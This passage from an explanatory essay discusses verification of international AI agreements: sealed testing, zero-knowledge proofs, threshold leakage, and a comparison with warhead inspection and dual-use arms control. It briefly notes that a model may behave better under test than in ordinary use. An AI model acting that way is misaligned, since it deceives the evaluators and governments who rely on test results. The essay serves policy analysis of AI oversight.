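Testing in a sealed environment is closer to practical use. The developer puts in the model, the tester puts in the questions, and only the score comes out. This protects the tester's secrets as well as the developer's, which would suit a government that classifies its hacking tests. Bucknall and colleagues report early demonstrations that such a system can keep the test questions private. The United States and China would again have difficulty trusting the equipment, since a Chinese inspector would have as much reason to suspect an American chip as the Russians had to suspect a box from the IAEA.

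The most ambitious approach is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. Engineers have done this for ordinary software for decades, but Bucknall and colleagues considered the methods for language models "severely underdeveloped". Part of the problem is that nobody can specify what it means for a model never to deceive people as exactly as an engineer can specify what it means for a program never to write outside its own memory.

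*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining methods, so that a state would have to defeat several at once. It considers security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblowers. It acknowledges that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of these technologies.

None of these proposals has been tested in anything like the Princeton experiment with a frontier model and a hostile owner. They are also better suited to verifying facts about computing and test scores than to verifying safety. Methods that count chips are easier to build than methods that check behaviour, but they can only help show that a state is keeping to a limit.

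### What a perfect proof would still reveal

Even if engineers solved all these problems, a zero-knowledge proof would hide only the evidence for a statement, and the statement itself can still be sensitive. If an American company proved that its model could break into a power station's control system, rivals would know that such a model is possible and could not dismiss the claim as advertising.

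A statement that a model failed to reach a dangerous level is more reassuring, but it also limits what the rival has to imagine. Several such statements can reveal an exact score. The model in the invented system card completed 14 of 20 intrusions. If an inspector could choose the thresholds, five yes-or-no questions would be enough to find this out:

| Question | Answer | Possible scores left |
|---|---|---|
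| At least 10? | Yes | 10 to 20 |
| At least 15? | No | 10 to 14 |
| At least 12? | Yes | 12 to 14 |
| At least 13? | Yes | 13 or 14 |
| At least 14? | Yes | 14 |

The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance and limit how often anyone could ask them. The Trilateral Initiative had only three questions for each container, and a container of plutonium changes little from year to year. But AI developers release new models every few months, so governments would want to keep revising the thresholds, and each revision would give the inspector another question.

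The threshold also reveals information. If the American government set the limit for a hacking test at 16 of 20, Chinese officials would learn roughly what level of skill worries Washington. Developers would learn how far they could go without triggering a review, just as the owner of 3.7 kilograms of plutonium knows how much it can remove. The White House avoids this by classifying its threshold. But a pass can't reassure a foreign government much if that government doesn't know the threshold.

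Failed tests are a problem for AI inspections, as they are for warhead inspections. If a model failed a sealed test of whether it resists attempts to turn it against its owner, a foreign inspector would learn of a weakness that the inspector's government could exploit. The developer could reduce this risk by running the test privately first and inviting the inspector only once the model passed. But the inspector would then see only passes and wouldn't know how many failures came before them.

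### Why a model is harder to check than a warhead

AI models are easier to compare than warheads in one respect. Anyone with the digital fingerprints of two copies of a model's weights can tell whether the copies are identical, without neutron measurements or a long calculation. An inspector could easily confirm that the model a company is using today is the one that passed a test last month.

But AI has no equivalent of the genuine warhead. Inspectors can confirm that a warhead is real by matching it to one known to be genuine. To check a model's safety the same way, they would need a model that everyone accepts as safe, and nobody knows how to certify one. As with Marleau and colleagues' empty containers, matching fingerprints would show only that two models are the same, even if both were dangerous.

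A model's behaviour also depends on its instructions and the tools it can use, as well as its weights. The same model can answer a schoolchild's questions or search a company's network for flaws. Another day of training can change it substantially. Unlike plutonium, a model may also behave better during a test than in ordinary use. Proof that a model passed 1,000 tests is therefore weaker evidence of how it will handle its next million tasks than three green lights are of what a container holds.

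Information barriers also don't help inspectors find a more dangerous model that the company hasn't declared, because they work only on objects the owner has already handed over.

### Telling civilian and military uses apart

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers a way to judge how much these difficulties matter. It studies 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from warships to cyber weapons, nearly all of which also have civilian uses. Two features help explain where states agreed on limits: how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely armies and the economy use the technology. As in Coe and Vaynman's account, inspections must be more intrusive when military and civilian uses look alike, and they expose more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

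| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspection |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons and weapons against satellites: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner of this table the "dead zone", because states there need thorough inspections but find them too risky to allow. They recognize that politics, as well as technology, affects whether states agree.

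General-purpose AI seems to belong in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe use four criteria to judge how easily a technology's uses can be told apart: its physical properties, how states develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. A warship has guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, and converting one into the other takes months in a dockyard. But the same model file in the same data centre may be able to both repair software and attack it, and a user can switch between the two by typing a different instruction. Banks, hospitals and armies may all use that file, so an inspector who looked closely at how they use it would see many unrelated secrets.

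A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to check than a promise not to use AI for attacks, at least while dangerous models need very large data centres.

If information barriers and zero-knowledge proofs let inspectors check a data centre without learning anything else, it would matter much less that the same building serves banks and hospitals. AI would then be more like nuclear technology, where military and civilian work are also hard to tell apart but states have accepted intensive inspections. Inspectors would still need a test that separates dangerous uses from harmless ones. Physicists can identify weapons-grade plutonium by its distinctive mix of isotopes, but AI researchers have not yet found anything comparable in a model's weights.
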